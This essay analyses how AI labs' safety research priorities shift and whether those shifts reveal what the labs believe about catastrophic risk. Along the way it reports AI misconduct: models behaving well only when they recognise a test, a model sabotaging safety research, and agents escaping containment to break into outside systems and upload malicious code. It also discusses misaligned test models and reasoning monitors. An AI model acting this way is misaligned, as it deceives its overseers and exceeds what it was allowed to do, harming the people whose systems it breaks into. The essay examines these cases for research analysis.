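In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to work out everything that happens inside a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they now start with a practical safety problem and try the simplest method first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had worked with Olah at Anthropic. Earlier that year, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the most ambitious version of interpretability Nanda had once dreamed of was "probably dead".

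Disappointing results were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately these could reproduce a model's internal activity from a small number of concepts. The scores improved, but the researchers didn't know what a better score meant for safety. They learned more when they tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a detector built from recognisable concepts would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided they weren't useful enough to justify so much effort.

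A success at Anthropic also influenced the team. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from just one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders had done no better. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discussed this study first among those that had influenced his thinking.

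Changed beliefs about danger seem to have mattered much less. Nanda and colleagues gave extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence was only two to five years away, but thought quick feedback would be valuable even if it was 20 years away. Eight months earlier, Amodei had also expected powerful AI soon and wanted to detect deceptive models, but he concluded that Anthropic should expand its programme. They disagreed mainly about tractability. Amodei thought researchers were close to a breakthrough, while Nanda's team thought their understanding was useful but very incomplete and saw no sign that the largest gaps would close.

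New staff don't explain the change either, since the same person led the team before and after it. The team gave up its earlier work because of the results, then chose its new work largely by comparative advantage. It looked for neglected safety problems that suited its members' existing skills in altering a model's internal activity, investigating one behaviour in depth and testing competing explanations for it.

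### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change about a year later. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

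Lindsey's reasons have more to do with danger than those of Nanda's team. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning goes unwritten, monitors have to look inside the model. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed to find out why.

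This is the change that best fits the threat-model explanation, because the researchers saw new evidence of danger and changed their work in response. But other motives would favour the same research. A company whose model has attacked someone's computers needs to reassure customers and regulators, and Lindsey lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment as a growing need.

It is harder to tell whether disappointment contributed, as it did at Google DeepMind. Some of the latest technical results were encouraging. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026) challenged the old view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts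 at once.

Nick Cammarata had reached a similar conclusion the month before in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata, who worked with Olah at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to an image model that had helped persuade researchers of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata blames the original confusion on design flaws and weak tools.

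If these results hold up for the largest models, full understanding may be more achievable than Nanda's team thought. But the results came too late to have influenced a change that Anthropic's team had been making all year, so disappointment with earlier methods may still have played a part. They also show how new people can reopen a subject, since Jasmine Shone, who did the research as an Anthropic fellow, took up an approach that most specialists had abandoned.

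Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore reached similar priorities from different starting points. Path dependence correctly predicts that both teams would stay in interpretability, but not that Anthropic, where Olah's ambition to understand everything was most firmly established, would also put practical work first.

### The forecast about misaligned test models

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that deliberately misaligned test models would remain unattractive to AI companies, with the possible exception of Anthropic.

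Anthropic did continue the work. In March 2025, its researchers published a study in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. Learning to cheat also led the model to other bad behaviour, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

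Its rivals also took up the work, helped by a discovery from outside the labs. In early 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in general. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, gave researchers an easy way to make a misaligned model. By June, OpenAI had trained models to give bad advice in narrow areas and had found an internal pattern that helped predict when the misbehaviour would spread. That month, Nanda and a Google DeepMind colleague co-wrote a paper on small models built to show the same effect, though its first authors worked elsewhere.

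Interpretability researchers then began testing their tools on misaligned models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method uses one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. AI agents with this tool investigated an intentionally misaligned model better than agents without it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared such models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, to find hidden behaviour.

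That makes at least six studies from March 2025 to November 2026: four from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one co-written by Google DeepMind staff. The 2024 count has only one paper in this category over 31 months. But most of the growth would not show up under the old counting rules, because only two of the six studies would clearly count as research on misaligned test models. The OpenAI study and two of the Anthropic studies are mainly about interpretability, so they would probably be counted under interpretability instead. The paper with Google DeepMind co-authors would be excluded because of its first authors.

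The forecast was therefore right about Anthropic and too pessimistic about its rivals. It also left out an important use for the research. If auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing wrong, they can't tell whether the model is safe or their tools are bad. When researchers plant the faults themselves, they know what the tools should find. A tool that finds only three of ten planted faults gives little reassurance when it finds none in a new version of Claude. Nanda and colleagues say they changed their approach partly because researchers had become better at building such models and could use them to check their methods against a known answer.

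Anthropic used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A company that can audit its models well may be able to release them sooner or avoid an expensive failure. Product synergy could therefore help explain why the work spread, but not why Anthropic started it, because these tools didn't exist then.

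The legal risk may also have been smaller than Delaney and colleagues expected. A fault that researchers put into a test model doesn't prove the company's product has it. A pre-release audit that finds a real problem in Claude carries more legal risk, but Anthropic published some of those findings too.

Concern about future systems explains the early work better than any commercial incentive does. Evan Hubinger, who led the January 2024 experiment, had been writing about deceptive AI since 2019, before he joined Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. Someone who holds both beliefs has a strong reason to build misaligned models, because the faults they fear are rare in current ones. Hubinger also brought the topic with him to Anthropic,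 as the talent explanation predicts, so the threat model behind the work may have been his before it was the company's.

Reputation only partly fits as an explanation. Reports of deceptive AI can frighten customers, but they may also attract safety researchers and help convince governments that the danger is real. Delaney and colleagues recognised that demonstrations of deceptive AI could improve non-experts' understanding.

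In the table below, an explanation fits interpretability only if it accounts for Anthropic's unusually large role. It fits studies of deliberately misaligned models only if it explains why Anthropic began this work or why other labs joined in.

| Explanation | Anthropic's interpretability work | Misaligned test models |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | **Partly fits:** the work could expose deceptive models, but rivals fear them too | **Fits:** Anthropic studied faults that its researchers expected in future models, despite weak incentives |
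| Product synergy | **Fails:** the programme is older than the company, and rivals could also sell explanations | **Partly fits:** no use at first, but the models now help to test auditing tools |
| Founders and path dependence | **Fits:** Olah had already pursued the programme at Google and OpenAI | **Fails:** the work began after Anthropic's founding and spread to labs with other histories |
| Talent and comparative advantage | **Fits:** Anthropic began with specialists and attracted more | **Partly fits:** Hubinger brought the topic, but rivals joined without hiring its pioneers |
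| Tractability | **Partly fits:** explains the field's popularity and changes of method, but not Anthropic's early lead | **Fits:** rivals joined when the models became easier to build |
| Reputation | **Partly fits:** the work attracts recruits, but would do so for any lab | **Partly fits:** the results may alarm customers but persuade recruits and governments |

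## When is a mix evidence of what a lab believes about catastrophic risk?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson proposed this method, now called revealed preference, in 1938. Suppose a shopper with £10 can buy a book for £10 or a meal for £9. If the shopper buys the book, an economist can conclude that they prefer it to the meal, because they could have bought the meal instead. But if the restaurant was closed, the purchase doesn't show which they prefer.

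Beliefs are harder to infer than preferences, because most choices depend on both. A woman carrying an umbrella may think rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely but hate getting wet, or she may be returning the umbrella to a friend. An observer has to know her alternatives, how much trouble the umbrella is to carry and what she wants to achieve to work out what she believes about the weather.

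In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how bets can separate what people believe from what they want. If someone would rather win £100 when it rains than £100 when it stays dry, they presumably think rain is more likely than not, since the prize is the same. The method fails when the event changes what the prize is worth to the person betting. A lab that had just lost control of its models might have no use for the money, so even a bet on an AI catastrophe wouldn't show how likely the lab thinks one is.

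Delaney and colleagues had the same difficulty predicting research mixes from companies' values, and left values out of their 2024 analysis. They also thought companies might become more profit-driven as the money at stake grew. If nobody can predict a lab's mix from its values, nobody can infer those values from the mix either.

### A model of how a lab divides its effort

A simple model shows what an outsider would need to know. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A lab puts an amount of effort *x* into each category of safety research and chooses the amounts that make this sum as large as possible:

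*w*₁*a*₁ ln(*x*₁) + *w*₂*a*₂ ln(*x*₂) + …

Here *w* is the weight the lab gives to the danger a category addresses, which depends on how likely and how bad the lab thinks that danger is. *a* covers everything else that makes work in a category worthwhile to the lab, including tractability, staff skills, usefulness to products and credit from outsiders. The natural logarithm, ln, means that each extra researcher in a category adds less value than the one before.

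The next unit of effort in a category is worth *wa*/*x*. The lab keeps moving people towards the categories where this value is highest until it is the same everywhere, which happens when each *x* is proportional to *w* × *a*:

share of category 1 = *w*₁*a*₁ / (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …)

Suppose a lab gives misalignment a weight of 0.8 and misuse a weight of 0.2, but effort against misuse is four times as effective. Weight times effectiveness is the same for both (0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4), so the lab splits its effort evenly. Another lab gives the two dangers equal weight and finds effort equally effective against both, so it also splits its effort evenly. An outsider who sees only the mixes can't tell that the two labs weigh the dangers differently.

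An outsider who knew how effective effort against each risk was could divide the lab's mix by those figures to recover the weight the lab gives each risk. But any error about effectiveness becomes an error about the lab's beliefs. If the outsider knows only that effort against misuse is between a quarter as effective and four times as effective as effort against misalignment, an even split is consistent with any weight on misalignment from 20 to 80 per cent.

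Even if we knew the payoffs perfectly, a lab's mix could show at most which dangers it fears more than others. If the lab became ten times as afraid of every danger, every *w* would rise tenfold and the shares would stay the same. Evidence of its overall fear of catastrophe would have to come from elsewhere, such as how much it spends on safety or how long it is willing to delay a product.

### How much should one observation change an outsider's mind?

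The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An outsider multiplies their odds from before the observation by this ratio to get their odds afterwards.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab is seriously worried about losing control of its models, then learns that the lab does a lot of research on misalignment. Perhaps 60 per cent of worried labs would do that much, but so would 40 per cent of unworried labs, because the work suits their staff or their products. A worried lab is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as an unworried one to have such a mix, which raises the probability that this lab is worried from 50 to 60 per cent.

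If the lab instead does something expensive that 30 per cent of worried labs would do and only 3 per cent of unworried ones, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to about 91 per cent. A more sceptical outsider, starting at 20 per cent, would end at 27 per cent after seeing the mix alone, or 71 per cent after seeing the expensive act alone.

In this example, most worried labs never perform the expensive act, so an outsider learns little when a lab doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72, which lowers the probability that the lab is worried only from 50 to 42 per cent.

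A mix that persists for years may be almost no stronger as evidence than a single year's mix, because path dependence makes next year's mix resemble this year's whatever the lab believes. If each of five years counted as a separate observation with a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 7.6 and the probability 88 per cent.

### Conditions for a fair inference

An outsider needs to know *x*, the effort in every category, to infer *w* from a mix. Papers are a poor measure of *x* because labs publish some kinds of research more readily than others.

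The model also assumes that someone weighed the dangers and chose how much of each kind of research to do. A lab that runs a safety evaluation because the law requires it would run it even if it saw no danger. If a lab lets researchers pick their own topics, its leaders may not have chosen the mix at all. We can fairly infer leaders' beliefs from the mix only if they had real alternatives and chose among them.

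If safety research also improves a product or attracts recruits, a lab could do a lot of it for those reasons alone. Research with little benefit beyond safety is better evidence of what the lab believes about catastrophic risk, although tractability and skill still affect how much of it the lab does.

An outsider can avoid much of the problem of measuring *a* by watching how a lab's mix changes. The ratio of effort between two categories equals (*w*₁/*w*₂) × (*a*₁/*a*₂). If staff, products and research methods stay the same, so does *a*₁/*a*₂, and any change in the ratio of effort must come from the weights. In that case, a lab that moves from an even split to 75 and 25 per cent has tripled the weight it gives the first danger relative to the second. The outsider can work this out without knowing either payoff. If the change also follows new evidence of danger, that evidence is an obvious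 reason for the weights to have moved.

But evidence of danger often changes a lab's incentives as well as its beliefs. Delaney and colleagues forecast in 2024 that if companies' systems began to seek power, the companies would have more immediate reasons to study this behavior and would find it easier to study because they could observe it. They based this forecast on incentives alone. Research on power-seeking would therefore be likely to grow after an alarming incident whether a lab was frightened or only wanted to protect its business.

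### When a category is missing

The model can't produce an empty category, because with logarithmic returns the first bit of effort is so valuable that a lab would put at least a little into every danger it fears. Real labs leave some categories empty, partly because a tenth of a researcher's time isn't enough to start a programme.

Replacing ln(*x*) with ln(1 + *x*) fixes this, since the first unit of effort is then worth only *wa*. Suppose *wa* is ten times as large for interpretability as for multi-agent safety. A lab with nine researchers puts all of them into interpretability, while a lab with 19 researchers and the same beliefs puts about one into multi-agent safety. An outsider who saw only the smaller lab might wrongly conclude that it had dismissed multi-agent risks.

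An organization may also abandon a category of research because it seems intractable, even if the organization greatly fears the danger it addresses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, was long a leading proponent of agent foundations. Delaney and colleagues note that it moved away from this research because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The move was not a sign that it had stopped worrying about AI.

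A lab may also leave a problem to others. The British government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and Delaney and colleagues expected the area to receive plenty of attention even if no company pursued it. That funding gives even a lab that thinks this work matters a reason to work on something else.

An empty category can be very misleading evidence of what a lab believes. The 2024 count found no papers on multi-agent safety, even though senior figures at two of the labs sat on the board of a foundation that funds this research. Some of the research might require rival developers to test their systems together, and companies may fear that this would break competition law. A lab can also do research in secret or under another name. For example, the 2024 count found no papers on controlling untrusted AI, but earlier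 methods in which one model helps people check another were technically similar.

### Whose beliefs?

People at the same lab can disagree about the danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees of more than one company felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety.

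Someone quoted by Fortune (2026) in September said the opposite, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both accounts could be true, since a senior researcher isn't necessarily an executive. Neither shows what share of staff holds each view, and people who talk to reporters about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues.

A mix can completely hide disagreement among a lab's safety researchers. Suppose half of a lab's 60 safety researchers give loss of control a weight of 0.9 and misuse 0.1, the other half give the reverse, and all of them work on the danger they fear more. The mix would be split evenly, and an outsider would conclude that the lab gives the two dangers equal weight, although none of its safety researchers does.

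Executives usually decide how much a lab spends on safety and when it releases a model, while researchers have more say over research topics. Where that is so, the mix is mainly evidence of what researchers fear, and budgets and delays are better evidence of what executives fear. Both companies' replies to Mills were about the kind of decisions executives usually make. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

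People also don't always act on what they believe. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Sharma described repeatedly seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions."

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause came after OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

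The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, an agent in a training exercise had found a gap in the network filters and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. Although the training already penalised such escapes, OpenAI said it would not restart that run and would begin a new one with more alignment measures.

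These decisions are expensive. Abandoning a run wastes the computing power already spent on it, and OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays" to its research. It later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Still, the company kept its current income because ChatGPT and its service for developers kept running as usual.

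The cost alone doesn't make the pauses strong evidence of belief in catastrophe. A carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes even though they pose no catastrophic risk, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers also has ordinary reasons to stop and fix the problem. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed government websites without authorisation. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Earlier that month, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to reassure governments while preparing to sell shares.

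If these pressures would lead 15 per cent of unworried labs to pause, rather than the 3 per cent in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2. An outsider who started at even odds should then put the probability that the lab is worried at 67 per cent, which isn't much more than the mix alone would justify.

OpenAI's own rules were another reason to slow down. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as at release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown followed from the framework. A company that obeys an old rule may be acting on the beliefs of whoever wrote it. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice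 of the internal group that oversees the framework, so obeying it was still partly a choice.

Comparing labs by their pauses can mislead too. A lab pauses when its safeguards fall short of the danger it sees, so a lab that is more worried but better prepared may have less reason to stop. In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of Anthropic's and OpenAI's usual roles, but the contrast doesn't show that OpenAI had become more worried than Anthropic.

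Holding back a model is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to release a stronger system called Model 2, which its staff were using heavily. The company told reporters that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Model 2 was one of these, Anthropic gave up little by keeping it private.

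OpenAI's actions during its first pause are more useful for judging its research mix than the pause itself. The company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at or above the level of its Sol model. It also tightened containment, applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, and moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. These changes meet some of the conditions for a fair inference.

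| Condition | OpenAI's shift in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The whole mix is visible | **Partly:** OpenAI described the new safeguards but gave no staff numbers by category |
| Leaders chose freely | **Partly:** the company's rules called for action, but leaders could have rejected the advice |
| The work has little other payoff | **No:** the same safeguards prevent embarrassing break-ins and reassure governments |
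| The change followed new evidence of danger | **Yes:** it came within weeks of the Hugging Face incident |
| Staff and products stayed the same | **No:** the safety teams had been reorganised in July, and a more capable model was nearly ready |

### Computing power and staff

The computing power a lab gives to safety research would be a good measure of its beliefs about catastrophic risk if outsiders could see the figure, because safety researchers compete for computing power with everyone else at the lab. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic has also said that demand has usually exceeded supply, so safety experiments use chips that could otherwise serve customers or train stronger models.

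Gan models a lab that he assumes starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. In the model, the speed of progress varies with the square root of the computing power used for capability research. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

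If this lab doubles its safety share to 10 per cent by taking computing power from capability research, that research slows to √(45/50), or about 95 per cent, of its former pace. Because the lab's computing power keeps growing, it reaches the end point about 18 days late. Taking the same computing power from customers instead would reduce its sales but leave the date unchanged.

In this scenario, doubling the safety share delays a lab by somewhat more than 11 days, the length of OpenAI's second pause. An unpublicized change in how a lab uses its chips could therefore delay it as much as a widely reported pause, and be as informative about its leaders' beliefs. But labs rarely publish such figures, and Gan notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder than detecting that chips are in use.

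The few public figures are easy to misread. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. In August 2026, the company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The second figure has a much smaller base. If the monitored activity took up 30 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, for example, monitoring would add the equivalent of 6 per cent of the total. That computing power also goes to safeguards rather than research. But OpenAI had put the monitoring into operation, whereas it reportedly never kept the 2023 promise.

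Moving staff to safety work can also require a lab to give up product work. Anthropic's models escaped from badly configured test environments and reached real servers, and in one case uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Afterwards, according to the Chinese newspaper, the company moved about 150 product engineers to its safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. Taking that many people off products is hard to dismiss as publicity. But some of them may be working on keeping Claude running smoothly, which customers also pay for.

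### Pledges that labs weakened

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute also concluded that reassurances from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to what their companies did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its graders largely share its concerns. Those views may have affected how the graders judged the changes, but the changes are documented.

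Labs that drop a promise to pause alone have not necessarily become less worried about catastrophe. Suppose a lab puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. If it pauses alone, its rivals carry on and the risk falls only to 18 per cent. If everyone pauses, the risk falls to 5 per cent. If the lab is willing to pause only when doing so lowers the risk by at least 5 percentage points, it should drop its promise to pause alone and support a joint pause, even though its estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

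A lab that puts the risk at 1 per cent could take the same public position. It would gain by dropping the old promise, and it could safely support a joint pause that it expected its rivals to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the institute found that every such offer depended on other companies and countries stopping too. Worried and unworried labs could both make these offers, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

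In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted use of its models over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). This episode shows why a lab might doubt that restraint on its own achieves much. The refusal was costly, so it is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders held the concern they stated. It is much weaker evidence of how much they feared losing control of AI, because their stated concern was about what governments might do with it.

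The pledges also predicted behaviour poorly. OpenAI paused in August without waiting for its rivals, a month after the institute listed it among the companies backing away from such promises. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that labs should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. An outsider who inferred OpenAI's beliefs from its pledges in July would have had to reverse that conclusion by October, although the company's leaders may have changed their minds in between.

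### The case for reading beliefs from the mix

There is still a good argument that a lab's research mix reveals its beliefs. The mix results from hundreds of ordinary decisions about whom to hire and which project to continue. Skilled safety researchers are scarce, so each decision means giving up some other work. Pauses and refusals, by contrast, are rare, and they usually follow a crisis and involve lawyers.

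The factors behind the rival explanations may themselves partly reflect a lab's beliefs, since over several years a lab can choose which specialists to train, which tools to build and which products to design. In the model's terms, a lab with a high *w* for some danger will gradually raise the matching *a*. On this view, explaining Anthropic's mix by its talent leaves open why the company chose to collect that talent.

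But path dependence can also raise *a* by accident, and after five years the lab looks as though it planned to specialize. Changes in a mix don't always follow changes in fear. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, abandoned its main line of research because the results were disappointing.

Delaney and colleagues' forecasts offer a fairer test. They considered incentives and ignored values, so beliefs are a plausible explanation wherever a lab departed from what incentives favoured. The clearest departure is Anthropic's early work on deliberately misaligned test models, which offered no prospect of a product and carried some legal risk. Suppose that 40 per cent of labs worried about catastrophic risk would have done such work in 2024, compared with 10 per cent of unworried ones. Worried labs would then be four times as likely to do it, and an outsider who started at even odds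 that Anthropic was worried should have moved to 80 per cent.

By late 2026, the same research had become useful for checking whether auditing tools work, and rival labs had started doing it. If 80 per cent of worried labs and 60 per cent of unworried ones would now do it, the ratio is only 1.3, and the probability that a lab doing it is worried is 57 per cent. So a category of research is most informative about a lab's beliefs before it becomes easy, useful or fashionable, but at that stage it probably consists of only one or two papers. Even the early work is better evidence about Evan Hubinger, who led it, and about the managers who gave him staff and computing power, than about the company as a whole.

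A lab's mix would be just as informative in the opposite situation, when other reasons for safety work fade. In the autumn of 2026, a lab had much to gain from safety work whatever it believed about catastrophic risk, because its agents were in the news and governments were watching. If that attention passes, only a worried lab will keep people on safety work instead of returning them to its products. An outsider would learn more about what Anthropic's leaders believe by finding out how many of its 150 engineers still worked on safety a year later than by counting its papers again.
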